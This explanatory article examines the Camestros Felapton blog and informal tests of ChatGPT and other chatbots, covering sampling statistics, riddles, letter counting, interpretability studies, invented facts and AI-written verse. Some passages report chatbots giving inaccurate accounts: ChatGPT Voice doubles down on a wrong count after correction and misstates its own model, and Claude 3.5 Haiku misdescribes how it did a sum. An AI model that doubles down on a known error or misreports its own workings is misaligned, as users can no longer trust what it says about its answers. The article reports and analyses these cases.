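# Camestros Felapton's Blog Tests of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots

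## The blog and what its chatbot tests can show

Camestros Felapton is the pen name of a science-fiction fan writer and the title of the writer's blog, which began in May 2015. The blog covers science fiction and its awards, politics, logic and, more recently, generative AI (programs that produce text or pictures on request). The best known of these programs is ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Bloggers soon began testing it on riddles, factual questions, stories and verse, and publishing the results. How much such tests can show depends on how chatbots work and on the tester's method.

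Both halves of the pen name are names that medieval teachers made up for valid forms of the syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises. The vowels in each name show the types of statement in the argument, in order. A stands for "all are", E for "none are", I for "some are" and O for "some are not". Felapton is therefore E, A, O, as in "No cats are dogs, all cats are animals, so some animals are not dogs." Camestros is A, E, O, as in "All robots are machines, no cats are machines, so some cats are not robots." In modern logic, both arguments are valid only with the added assumption that cats exist.

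Timothy the Talking Cat is a purple comic character on Felapton's blog. In *The Ultimate Tim Crossover* (2026), Felapton has all the inconsistent versions of Timothy fight one another, and *Felapton Towers Outages* (2026) is a mock apology for the failure of Timothy's robotaxis, bank and hair-loss medicine. The comedy often involves logic. *My Cat Was Nixon's Body Double* (2026) is about a liar who claims to be Richard Nixon. Felapton points out that the man's lying is no evidence against his claim, since one would expect the real Nixon to lie too.

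The blog's larger works include Debarkle, a serial history of the fight over the Hugo Awards, which have honoured science fiction since 1953. It has at least seventy chapters, with quotations and numbered notes. The Bookseller describes the Sad Puppies campaign at the centre of that fight as a four-year attempt by a group of authors to undercut the awards' "wokeness". Chapter 70 reaches 2019, when the sponsor of a prize for new writers removed the editor John W. Campbell's name from it. Another work, Robot Fabulas, has its own page on the blog's menu.

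### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a great deal of text to continue a text one token at a time. *My Dinner with ChatGPT*, an early test, describes a token as roughly one common word or a chunk of a less common one. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The chatbot then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a marker that ends the reply. In *GenAi v "Thinking" & "Reasoning"* (2026), Felapton calls this process "stochastic", which means partly random.

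The random draw is the main reason the same prompt can give different replies. Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is" a model gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 8% and everything else 2%. About one chat in twelve will name Sydney. Each later token depends on the text so far, so the rest of that reply may well explain how Sydney became the capital. The same model produces both the right and the wrong replies. Operators can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, but public chatbots usually keep some of it.

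Training on text alone would produce a program that continues documents rather than one that answers questions. *Collections* (2023), a blog post on ChatGPT and college essays, notes that ChatGPT's training also included substantial human input. People wrote example answers and ranked the program's replies, and OpenAI adjusted the model to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. Developers train newer reasoning models to work through intermediate steps before answering, but these models still write those steps token by token, and their replies still vary.

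### The tests on record

A blog test is an informal trial in which a writer gives a chatbot one or a few prompts and publishes the replies with comments. Two of Felapton's posts from late 2026 discuss generative AI at length, but neither is a test in this sense. In the first, dated 24 September 2026, Felapton asks whether words such as "thinking" and "reasoning" fit these programs. Felapton recalls that in 2024 it was easy to make ChatGPT and its rivals look foolish with tasks such as counting the letters in a word or comparing a kilo of feathers with two kilos of gold. The feathers question is an altered riddle, a well-known puzzle with one detail changed so that the familiar answer is wrong. Felapton doesn't give the prompts, the replies or the number of tries, or say who did the asking. In the second post, *GenAI is like a magnet for poor decision-making*, dated 6 December 2026, Felapton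 comments on a story that the editors of the journal *Daedalus* produced with chatbots and published under an invented author's name.

Felapton therefore describes how chatbots performed from memory, and the detailed evidence on the method comes from other people's tests. Two posts are also a small sample of a blog with about 1,270 archived posts between December 2022 and mid-November 2026.

Other writers left fuller records. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, had a series of short conversations with ChatGPT within weeks of its release to probe "its limits and capabilities", and published them as *Early Conversations with ChatGPT* (2022). The tasks ranged from a scene about a man and a bucket to a rap on the Book of Revelation. *My Dinner with ChatGPT* is broader. It covers physics, the history of philosophy, common-sense questions and exercises in style, and normally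 tries each prompt once. In April 2023, *no worries yet* gave ChatGPT a single puzzle from a logic textbook by Raymond Smullyan, about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here's Why*, in Scientific American, used a handful of text puzzles in the tradition of Martin Gardner, who wrote the magazine's column on mathematical games for many years.

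### What a few tries can establish

One wrong reply refutes the claim that a chatbot never gets a task wrong, but it does not show whether the chatbot fails on that task nearly always or one time in fifty.

If a model errs on a question with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, it gets all of *n* tries right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n* and fails at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a model that errs 20% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in five tries is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, so a tester will probably have a failure to show even though the model is usually right.

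A perfect score on a short test is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Ten correct answers out of ten are still consistent, at the usual 95% level, with an error rate as high as about 26%, found by solving (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05 for *p*. A model that fails a quarter of the time would get all ten right in about one of every eighteen such tests.

| Tries | Chance of at least one failure if the model errs 20% of the time | The same if it errs 5% of the time | Highest error rate that fits a clean run (95% confidence) |
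|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 26% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% | 14% |
| 60 | over 99.9% | 95% | 5% |

A tester would need 299 tries with no failures to bring the limit in the last column under 1%, and very few people run that many by hand for a blog post.

Testers naturally retry old failures on new models, and these comparisons over time need the same care. Suppose a chatbot failed a riddle once in 2024 and passed it once in 2026. If the error rate had stayed at 50% throughout, there would still be a one in four chance of that result. Five failures in 2024 followed by five successes in 2026 would be stronger evidence of change, because the chance of that sequence is at most about one in a thousand for any unchanged error rate. Even a few repeats can provide fair evidence of change if the tester reports all of them.

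Ten tries of the feathers riddle in one wording measure only the error rate on that version of the riddle. A model might fail every one of them and still solve most altered riddles. Wording can matter as much as subject. In *My Dinner with ChatGPT*, the tester asked who would win a fight between three mutant bananas and an irradiated avocado, and ChatGPT replied that it was not capable of determining such things. When asked for a story about the same fight, it wrote one in which the bananas won. A tester who stopped after the first prompt would have wrongly reported that ChatGPT could not pick a winner.

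### Where the method goes wrong, and where it is strong

The sums above assume that the tester reports every try, but *My Dinner with ChatGPT* opens by pointing out that it is too easy to try a dozen prompts, refresh each a handful of times, and report only the most interesting of some sixty replies. As the last row of the table shows, a model that errs only 5% of the time will almost certainly make at least one mistake in sixty tries. A tester looking for impressive replies can use the same practice to make a chatbot look better than it is.

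Readers also select for funny failures. Jennifer Sandlin's *ChatGPT failures make for truly hilarious content* (2026), on Boing Boing, recommends the videos of a YouTuber, Husk IRL, because the conversations in them are funny. Conversations chosen for that reason are a poor sample of a chatbot's replies. If a thousand people ask a chatbot a question that it gets wrong once in a hundred times, about ten of them will get a wrong answer, and people will share those screenshots, even if none of the ten did anything dishonest. Felapton's blog is likely to show some of the same selection, since comedy is one of its main features and the September post calls the old failures "comical tricks".

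Vague labels are probably a worse problem for anyone who wants to repeat a test. ChatGPT is the name of a product, and OpenAI has changed the model behind it many times. In 2024 alone, the name covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and, from September, the reasoning model o1-preview. These models differed a good deal on the sort of puzzle that testers like. Felapton's most exact label, "ChatGPT in 2024", could mean any of them. Shanahan did better by recording a version, but the label "GPT 3" was also imprecise, since OpenAI had built the first ChatGPT on the GPT-3.5 series.

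The effect of earlier chat is harder to spot. The model computes each reply from the whole conversation so far, so a hint in one message can produce the right answer to the next. *My Dinner with ChatGPT* compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its owner's body language. In the post's first exchange, the tester asked whether a brick on a 30-degree slope would creep down, creep up or stay put as it expanded in the day's heat and shrank at night. ChatGPT answered that it would stay put. The tester said this was incorrect and explained why, and ChatGPT then agreed that the brick would move, largely in the tester's own words. Anyone who saw only the second reply would credit ChatGPT with reasoning that the tester had supplied.

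The post avoids that problem because it prints whole sessions, using the first reply to each prompt unless otherwise noted. A full transcript also lets readers check the tester's reasoning. The question about the brick gives a coefficient of friction of 0.3. A block rests on a slope only if that coefficient is at least the tangent of the slope's angle. For this 30-degree slope the tangent is about 0.58, so the brick would slide down at once, regardless of the sun. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong for a simpler reason than the one the tester gave, and neither of them mentioned it.

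Published puzzles raise a different doubt. Smullyan's and Gardner's puzzles have been in print for decades, with solutions, and developers train models on text of that kind. A right answer to a famous puzzle therefore does little to show whether the program worked it out or recalled the solution. A wrong answer is more informative, since the program failed even though the solution may have been in its training text. The doubt grows with time, because a blogger who publishes a puzzle with its correct answer adds both to the text that later models may train on.

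Apparent inventions call for the same suspicion. In March 2023 Wordshore (2023), a member of the forum MetaFilter, posted about Sumplete, a number puzzle that ChatGPT had apparently designed, coded and named. A commenter relayed a remark from another site that somebody had had the same game on a phone for years, under the name Summer. The resemblance removes most of the reason to call Sumplete an invention, though it does not prove that ChatGPT drew on the older game.

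Using a new question solves this problem. Bloggers have an advantage here because they can make up a puzzle and use it the same day, while the makers of standard tests publish a fixed set of questions that becomes dated. If the tester wants to keep the form of an old puzzle, they can give the wolf, the goat and the cabbage nonsense names, change the numbers, or alter the detail on which the usual answer depends. Starting a new chat for each try removes hints from earlier messages.

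The tester's knowledge matters most when the reply is long and well written. In *My Dinner with ChatGPT*, the tester uses notes to check facts and tries out the code that ChatGPT produced. The tester also knew enough about the history of logic to object when ChatGPT credited the Stoics, rather than Aristotle, with the syllogism. A writer of seventy chapters on the Hugo Awards could likewise quickly find errors that most readers would miss in a chatbot's account of the Sad Puppies.

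## Puzzles, and whether chatbots reason

The two tasks Felapton recalls from 2024 went wrong for different reasons. Counting the letters in a word is hard for an LLM because it receives the word as tokens rather than separate letters. Comparing a kilo of feathers with two kilos of gold is easy arithmetic, but the question looks almost exactly like a famous riddle with a different answer.

### Counting letters

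Before an LLM processes a prompt, another program cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with a number. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model therefore received three numbers, and the number for "berry" contains no information about the two r's in that token. It could only have learned the spelling from its training text, where people seldom spell out common words. In 2024 chatbots often answered that "strawberry" had two r's instead of three, and the mistake became a standing joke about AI.

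If the model first writes the word with hyphens between the letters, each letter usually becomes its own token, which makes counting much easier. Some chatbots can also write and run a short program that counts the letters. Reasoning models often do one of these without a reminder, which is probably the main reason the trick stopped working on them.

Counting letters was still a problem for one OpenAI product, ChatGPT's Voice mode, in September 2026. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a clip in which the YouTuber Husk asked Voice how many e's there are in "seventeen". Voice said three. It then spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, and still said three, although there are four. Husk pointed this out repeatedly, but Voice never changed its answer.

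Tokens may explain the first reply but hardly the later ones, since by then the conversation contained the letters one at a time. It also contained Voice's wrong answer, which probably made another "three" more likely. Plant had already written about a "doubling down bias" in *ChatGPT*, a blog post about the program's logic.

The clip shows one conversation with an old model, which is too little to support Landymore's conclusion that chatbots are as prone as ever to getting simple questions wrong. An OpenAI employee told Husk that Voice ran on GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but had not done so here. Landymore has a stronger case in complaining that few users will know which model is answering them, since Voice itself had indicated that it ran on GPT-6.

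### Familiar puzzles and new ones

The original riddle asks which is heavier, a kilo of feathers or a kilo of gold. They weigh the same. Training text contains many copies of the riddle, often with an explanation that people wrongly choose the metal because it is dense. A model that continues this familiar pattern will give the usual answer and explanation, even when the gold in the prompt weighs two kilos.

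People make similar mistakes. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson reported in 1981 that when they asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answered two, even though they knew the ark was Noah's. One wrong answer to an altered riddle therefore shows that a person or program answered by recognising the question, at least on that occasion, but doesn't show an inability to reason.

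A chatbot can answer an unaltered puzzle correctly by recognizing it. The writer in Scientific American gave ChatGPT a puzzle in which one of three switches controls a light bulb upstairs, and the solver must work out which one while going up only once. ChatGPT immediately gave the standard solution: turn the first switch on for a while, turn it off, turn on the second and go up. If the bulb is lit, the second switch controls it; if it is dark but warm, the first does; if it is dark and cold, the third does. The magazine had published the same reasoning in 2014. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told the writer that whenever ChatGPT gets logic right, this merely proves that its training data contained a lot of such logic.

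ChatGPT did worse on the Smullyan puzzle in *no worries yet*, although that puzzle had also been published. A visitor to the island of knights and knaves asks A whether A is a knight or a knave but cannot make out the answer. B says that A claimed to be a knave, and C says that B is lying. Nobody on the island can claim to be a knave, since a knight would be lying and a knave would be telling the truth. B therefore lied, so C told the truth and is a knight. ChatGPT identified C correctly in two of four tries, the same as guessing would achieve on average. Even in those two, the tester found either a circular argument or a conclusion that did not follow.

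Older tests of GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, also produced about as many successes as failures. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, review 157 tests of common sense that they ran for a 2020 article, and count 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed replies. The claim in the article's title that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about" fits poorly with a success rate of 45%. The tests also used only about 80 distinct examples, almost all run at two settings. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander used six of the article's prompts in arguing that AI was on a clear path to human level. Six is a small share of 80, and a reader would want to know how the same model did on the rest.

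Plant made up a deliberately silly problem in which people from Aylesbury never wear shoes and John is from Abdon. The solution is unlikely to appear in any training text, so a model has to work from the premises instead of recalling an answer. Plant was much more impressed by ChatGPT's reasoning than by its general knowledge, which Plant called highly unreliable. Toyama holds nearly the opposite view, that the program's logic is only a by-product of the text it was trained on.

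An experiment with a problem from Plato's *Meno* is also evidence against the idea that ChatGPT simply looks up solutions, though it doesn't show that the chatbot reasons well. In the dialogue, Socrates asks a slave boy for a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy first suggests doubling the side, which gives four times the area. The answer is to draw the new square on the diagonal of the old one, because a square of side 1 has a diagonal of √2, and (√2)² = 2. Although this solution has been in circulation for about 2,400 years, the University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to "think on the fly"* reports that when two education researchers set the chatbot a version of the problem, it appeared to improvise and to make mistakes as a student might.

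### Felapton's argument about three words

Felapton considers whether chatbots reason by asking which of the words "intelligent", "think" and "reason" fit generative AI.

1. Machines have always done human jobs in their own way. A sewing machine uses a stitch that suits a machine, so a difference in mechanism does not decide whether a word applies.
2. Reasoning is a process. People are conscious of it, but it does not need consciousness, just as a machine that cooked would have to be complex but not conscious.
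3. In 2024 ChatGPT mainly worked out associations between words, without any premises about what the words meant.
4. Since then developers have linked LLMs to programs that follow chains of logic, and many of the old tricks no longer work.
5. What generative AI now does is therefore similar in function to reasoning, although the mechanics differ.

Felapton's answer to whether chatbots reason is "maybe a bit of stretch but maybe yes". Felapton answers "no, not really" to whether they think, and gives a plain no to whether they are intelligent.

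Felapton gives less support for the two negative verdicts, on "intelligence" and "thinking". Felapton admits to having no clear meaning for "intelligence" and relies on "vibes", but is open to forms of it very different from the human one. Felapton rejects "thinking" because, in Felapton's view, it presupposes some intelligence, so applying the word to a chatbot assumes what still needs proof. Yet Felapton readily says that a dog or a bird thinks between perceiving and acting. If similar function is enough for "reasoning", an opponent could ask why it isn't enough for "thinking". Felapton would presumably answer that reasoning is a procedure and thinking is not, or not only.

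There is a good historical case for treating reasoning as a procedure. Felapton points out that people had the idea of mechanising logic before they had computers, and the blog's name is an example. The F and p in "Felapton" are instructions that a student could follow without thinking about the argument's subject matter. The F means that the argument should be turned into a standard form called Ferio, and the p means that the student does this by weakening the preceding "all" statement to a "some" statement and swapping its terms. For example, "all cats are animals" becomes "some animals are cats". Together with "no cats are dogs", this implies that some animals are not dogs.

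### Did the chatbots of 2024 only associate words?

Researchers can test the claim about 2024 more directly than the rest of the argument, by looking inside a model of that period. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, non-reasoning model that the company had released in late 2024.

The researchers had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Association alone could produce that answer, since the two cities' names often occur together, so the researchers traced which features (patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to a concept) led to it. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for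 California, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is the strongest part of the evidence because it shows that the intermediate step helped cause the answer.

At least one LLM of 2024 could combine two facts without writing down the step between them. The study also found a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas, so association and inference worked side by side. Felapton wrote that ChatGPT was "mainly" associating words, and one example from another company's model does not refute that. The researchers also reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. However, the finding does rule out the stronger claim, common in arguments about AI, that a program which predicts the next token can only be making associations.

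Another result from the study supports Felapton's point about different mechanics. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. Haiku gave the right answer, but when asked how it had done the sum, it incorrectly described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one. Bloggers often read a chatbot's account of its own working, but that account may be a description the model learned from textbooks.

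### Where the improvement came from

Felapton describes one early fix as linking LLMs to outside solvers such as Wolfram Alpha, an online service that does algebra and other mathematics by fixed rules. The LLM turns the user's words into a query, the service computes the answer, and the LLM puts the answer back into words. Felapton calls this powerful but far from flawless. Felapton also compares it with how textbooks describe a person solving a word problem, but notes that real problem-solving involves more going back and forth.

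However, the link cannot explain much of the change since 2024, because Wolfram released its ChatGPT plugin in March 2023 and the jokes about letters and feathers still worked a year later. A solver doesn't help with the feathers riddle anyway, because the model makes its mistake when reading the question. If it sends the solver a query with one kilo of each, the solver will correctly report that they are equal.

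Training had a larger effect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper about teaching an LLM to reason by trial and error. The researchers gave a model problems that a simple program could check, in subjects such as mathematics and programming. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for setting out its working in the required format. They gave the first version, R1-Zero, no worked solutions to learn from. During training its replies grew longer, and it began to go back over its own steps.

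On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. The finished model, R1, which did learn from some worked examples, scored 79.8% on single answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses add almost nothing, unlike in a puzzle where C is either a knight or a knave. Recall probably does not explain the rise either, because any of these problems in the base model's training text would have helped the first score as well as the last. The researchers used the checking program only in training, and the model had no outside solver during the test.

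Around 2023, Plant complained that ChatGPT lacked an "inner monologue", and training like R1's more or less supplies one. This training also makes Felapton's "maybe yes" look cautious, because Felapton attributes reasoning to an LLM combined with a logic program, while R1 improved by getting better at producing the steps itself.

Newer chatbots can also write the solver they need. Math Misery?'s *Can your AI solve this HexSum (5, 20) Maze puzzle?* (2026) presents a puzzle that few people would want to solve by hand. The board has 91 numbered hexagons. The middle one is out of bounds and gives the target, 20. The player has to cover the other 90, using each once, with paths that each add up to 20. Each path must begin next to the end of the one before, and the whole chain must run from one corner to the opposite one. The 90 numbers add up to 600, so any solution has exactly 30 paths.

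Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, wrote a C program and returned a valid solution. ChatGPT gave up, though the blogger at Math Misery? suspected that it had run out of time on a limited plan and that a better OpenAI model might succeed. Fable turned a page of rules into correct code, including which hexagons touch when the rows differ in length, and the program did the searching. The solution is valid whether or not the model gets credit for solving the maze, which is a question much like Felapton's about words.

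### How far the old jokes still apply

Felapton mocks AI "boosterism" but also sees "a bit of a gap" between anti-AI rhetoric and what the programs can now do. Fable's success with the maze from Math Misery? is some evidence of that gap. The prompt made the task easier, though, because it included all the numbers as text as well as showing the board, so Fable did not have to read them from the picture.

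Toyama's explanation, that correct logic merely reflects logic in the training data, only partly explains the maze result. Fable may well have learned how to write a search program from its training text, but that text is unlikely to have included a solution to this particular board.

Cryptic crosswords are harder for the chatbots, partly because they depend on letters. In *I Gave the Hardest Cryptic Crossword I Could Find*, Hawking (2026) tested chatbots on five clues from a notoriously difficult Australian puzzle published only four days earlier. Out of 50, Hawking gave 27 to ChatGPT, 21 to a program called Oreate and 7 to Claude Sonnet 5. Hawking's own score was 40.

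The first clue was "Wolfed peanut brittle, finally gluten-free! (3,2)". "Brittle" signals an anagram of PEANUT, and "finally gluten-free" removes N, the last letter of "gluten". The remaining letters make ATE UP, which means "wolfed". Claude offered EAT UP, which has the right letters but the wrong tense. ChatGPT still had some trouble counting letters. At first it rejected AT INTERVALS, the correct answer to the second clue, as the wrong length. It also misstated the word lengths Hawking had asked for as two and eight letters, or two and eleven, when the clue said two and nine.

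The scores exaggerate the human lead, though. Hawking calls the marks "entirely arbitrary" and took points off the chatbots for slowness or for needing an explanation, but gave a full ten for each of the four clues that Hawking solved. Oreate solved both of the first two clues and got 13 out of 20, but would have got 20 under the rule Hawking applied to the human entrant. Claude's total of 7 came entirely from those two clues. Hawking remarks that it "then wanted money", which suggests that a limit on free use ended its test early. The human entrant was also not a typical solver, having co-founded a blog about this crossword.

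## Invented facts, fiction and verse

A chatbot's false sentences about books or prizes read just like its true ones, so readers must already know the facts or look them up to tell them apart. With a cryptic clue, solvers can check the answer against the clue itself, because the definition and the wordplay must lead to the same word.

### A novella that nobody wrote

ChatGPT wrote a short biography of the science-fiction writer Corey J. White. It named three real books, *Killing Gravity*, *Void Black Shadow* and *Static Ruin*. It also listed a novella, *The Sea of the Dead*, as having won an Aurealis Award, an Australian prize for speculative fiction, in 2018. White had written no such book, and noted that ChatGPT had also invented one for somebody called Matt. When White asked what the novella was about, ChatGPT began to describe its future setting.

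The novella is a confabulation, a false statement that a chatbot produces as confidently as a true one. Many people call this a hallucination. A liar believes the statement is false and wants to deceive, but this exchange can be explained without either. If a bookseller's website had wrongly listed the novella under White's name and ChatGPT had learned it from there, ChatGPT would have been repeating an error rather than inventing one. If White had asked for an imaginary book with an imaginary prize, the same sentences would have been fiction. The wording could be identical in every case, so a tester has to check the prompt and search for a possible source before calling a false statement a confabulation.

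In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject "confabulation", "hallucination" and "bullshitting" as words for chatbot mistakes. Doctors use "confabulation" for false memories that some patients with brain damage sincerely report. "Hallucination" suggests faulty perception, and "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, suggests a speaker who doesn't care whether a statement is true. Pantsar and Fabry argue that a metaphor helps only if the two things are similar enough, parts of one correspond to parts of the other, and people understand the thing used for comparison. "Life is hell" fails the third test, since many people understand life better than hell. Pantsar and Fabry ask what anyone would lose by giving up mental metaphors for chatbot mistakes.

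A short name that separates inventions from repeated errors is useful, because correcting a website may fix a repeated error but does nothing about an invention. "Confabulation" is a reasonable label for inventions, as long as nobody takes it for an explanation of them.

Felapton's two posts from late 2026 contain no evidence on facts, stories or verse, so the evidence here, as with the puzzles, comes from other people's tests.

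### Why chatbots guess

Pantsar and Fabry attribute factual mistakes to how LLMs learn. LLMs learn general patterns in training, so they are likely to get a fact wrong when it doesn't fit any pattern well. Pantsar and Fabry consider a chatbot without factual mistakes unrealistic, and they avoid the word "bug" because the software is usually running as its programmers intended.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Kalai and colleagues published in September 2025, quantifies part of this for facts such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's mathematics implies that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong straight after that training. This is because the share of facts that appear only once is a guide to how many facts of the same kind the text leaves out.

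The researchers also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong. Bloggers can use the same check by repeating a question in new chats. Details that change are probably guesses, though consistent ones may also be false.

A model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most of those tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

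Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average by answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that answers when it is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average, and one that answers when it is 90% sure gains 0.6.

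OpenAI's own results show how much the scoring matters. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that its makers chose because models found them difficult. The company reported these results for two of its smaller models without web search:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points if each wrong answer costs one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
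| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

The older model, o4-mini, wins narrowly on the usual scoring, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a mechanism that can produce a guess instead of a refusal. Features for declining to answer are active by default, and features that respond to a familiar name suppress them. Haiku answered basketball when the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up. When they then activated the features for a known answer, Haiku replied that Batkin played chess.

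The same thing can happen without interference. Haiku recognised the name of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, but when the Anthropic team asked for one of his papers, it gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. White's biography may be a similar case. Three published books could make a name familiar enough to trigger an answer without supplying enough facts to complete it. This is only a guess, because the chatbot that wrote the biography came from a different company than the model the team studied.

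Web search helps by giving the model relevant text, so it has less to recall. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that, with search on, 4.8% of GPT-5-thinking's replies to typical ChatGPT prompts contained a major factual error, compared with 22% for its earlier model o3. Without search, GPT-5-thinking answered 40% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly. The difference between 4.8% and 40% overstates the benefit of search because the SimpleQA questions are much harder than typical prompts. Users can learn little from a single "hallucination rate" for a chatbot unless they know what sort of questions were used to measure it.

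A newer model has also found a fact that specialists had failed to find. Nield (2026), in *ChatGPT-6.2 Astra solves a historical sketchbook puzzle*, reports that the model took 22 minutes to name the anonymous maker of an 1808 sketchbook from Canada, a task experts had called "almost impossible". This question was far harder than White's, but one success is not enough to estimate an error rate.

Chatbots are still unreliable at identifying things from pictures. In *GPT and Claude go to heraldry school*, Quenneville (2026) asked several models to identify a coat of arms photographed on holiday. In the intermediate steps, one model backtracked while another grew more committed to its answer. Working through a question before answering lets a model drop a bad first guess, but the model can also use those steps to justify it.

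### Verse that rhymes

Poems and stories are allowed to be invented, so the tester has to judge something other than truth. The easiest thing to judge is surface fluency, which is how correct and well formed the writing is, regardless of its content. Readers can easily see the difference between fluency and quality in verse because they can check the rhymes and count the syllables.

On 4 December 2022, four days after ChatGPT's release, a member of MetaFilter posted a poem by the chatbot under the title *ChatGPT: your source for banal songs, stories, and poems*. It consists of seven rhyming couplets about ChatGPT, in uneven metre. One line of eight syllables is paired with one of twenty: "And even biblical verses on PB&J's stuck in VCRs, it's true". Five of the couplets contain a phrase such as "you see", "it's true" or "that's key" that does little except supply a rhyme. The poster probably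 supplied the subject matter, since the poem mentions jokes about ChatGPT that were only days old and could not have been in its training text.

Those phrases read as if the writer looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Anthropic's study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku picked a rhyme in advance, even though it writes one token at a time. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and features for "rabbit" became active before Haiku began the second line. It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the rhyme word had shaped the rest of the line.

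Haiku could therefore plan several words ahead, which is an advance on tacking "it's true" onto a line. The result still isn't good verse. Comparing hunger to a starving rabbit is muddled, and the line the researchers produced by interfering is arguably better.

In November 2024 the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published an experiment with poems by ten well-known poets and imitations by GPT-3.5, the generation of model behind the first ChatGPT. They asked 1,634 people which poems humans had written. The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the imitations more highly overall than the real poems. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts find the machine's poems easier to understand, and mistake difficulty in a human poem for a machine's incoherence. If so, the ratings partly measure surface fluency.

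### Stories and their editors

Gizmodo published an early science-fiction horror story in which ChatGPT wrote all but one sentence of the prose. The journalist supplied the title and chapter names, shortened about a dozen scenes and removed others because the chatbot kept repeating itself. Even after this editing, the journalist thought the result was closer to 1950s pulp fiction than to "serviceable fiction". A reader who saw only the finished story would underestimate how much ChatGPT had repeated itself, and might credit it with pacing that came from the cuts.

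Style is easier to imitate than structure, and readers can't reliably tell who wrote a text. A commenter dismissed an article by Jenny List, who writes for the technology site Hackaday, as the work of a "Dumb AI". In *ChatGPT & Me. ChatGPT Is Me!*, List (2025) then tested whether ChatGPT could imitate her writing and found that it could, though not exactly. The commenter's mistake is a reason not to judge a text's quality by whether it "sounds like AI".

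In a larger study from October 2025, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had writers with graduate training in creative writing, as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 prize-winning authors. Then 159 readers, divided into experts and others, compared pairs of passages without knowing whether a person or a chatbot had written each one. The study reports odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers favour the human writers.

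When the chatbots were given only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human passages, with odds ratios of 0.13 for quality and 0.16 for closeness to the author's style. Other readers had mixed views. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further (fine-tuned it) on the complete works of individual authors. After that, the experts preferred the chatbot passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for style. The researchers traced the change largely to the loss of machine mannerisms such as clichés. The best detection software flagged 97% of the earlier chatbot passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

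This is good evidence that further training can remove the usual chatbot style, and that the style isn't a limit on what LLMs can write. It is weaker evidence of storytelling ability, because a 450-word passage doesn't need much plot and the author being imitated had already supplied the voice. The human writers were also imitating someone else's style, so they may not have been at their best.

### "The Last Hours"

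The autumn 2026 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, is about how fiction imagines AI. Its guest editors were Daniela Rus, a computer scientist at MIT, and the novelist Joanna Scott. They included "The Last Hours" among stories by human authors. Its AI narrator, Sim Lian, imagines the end of Alan Turing's life.

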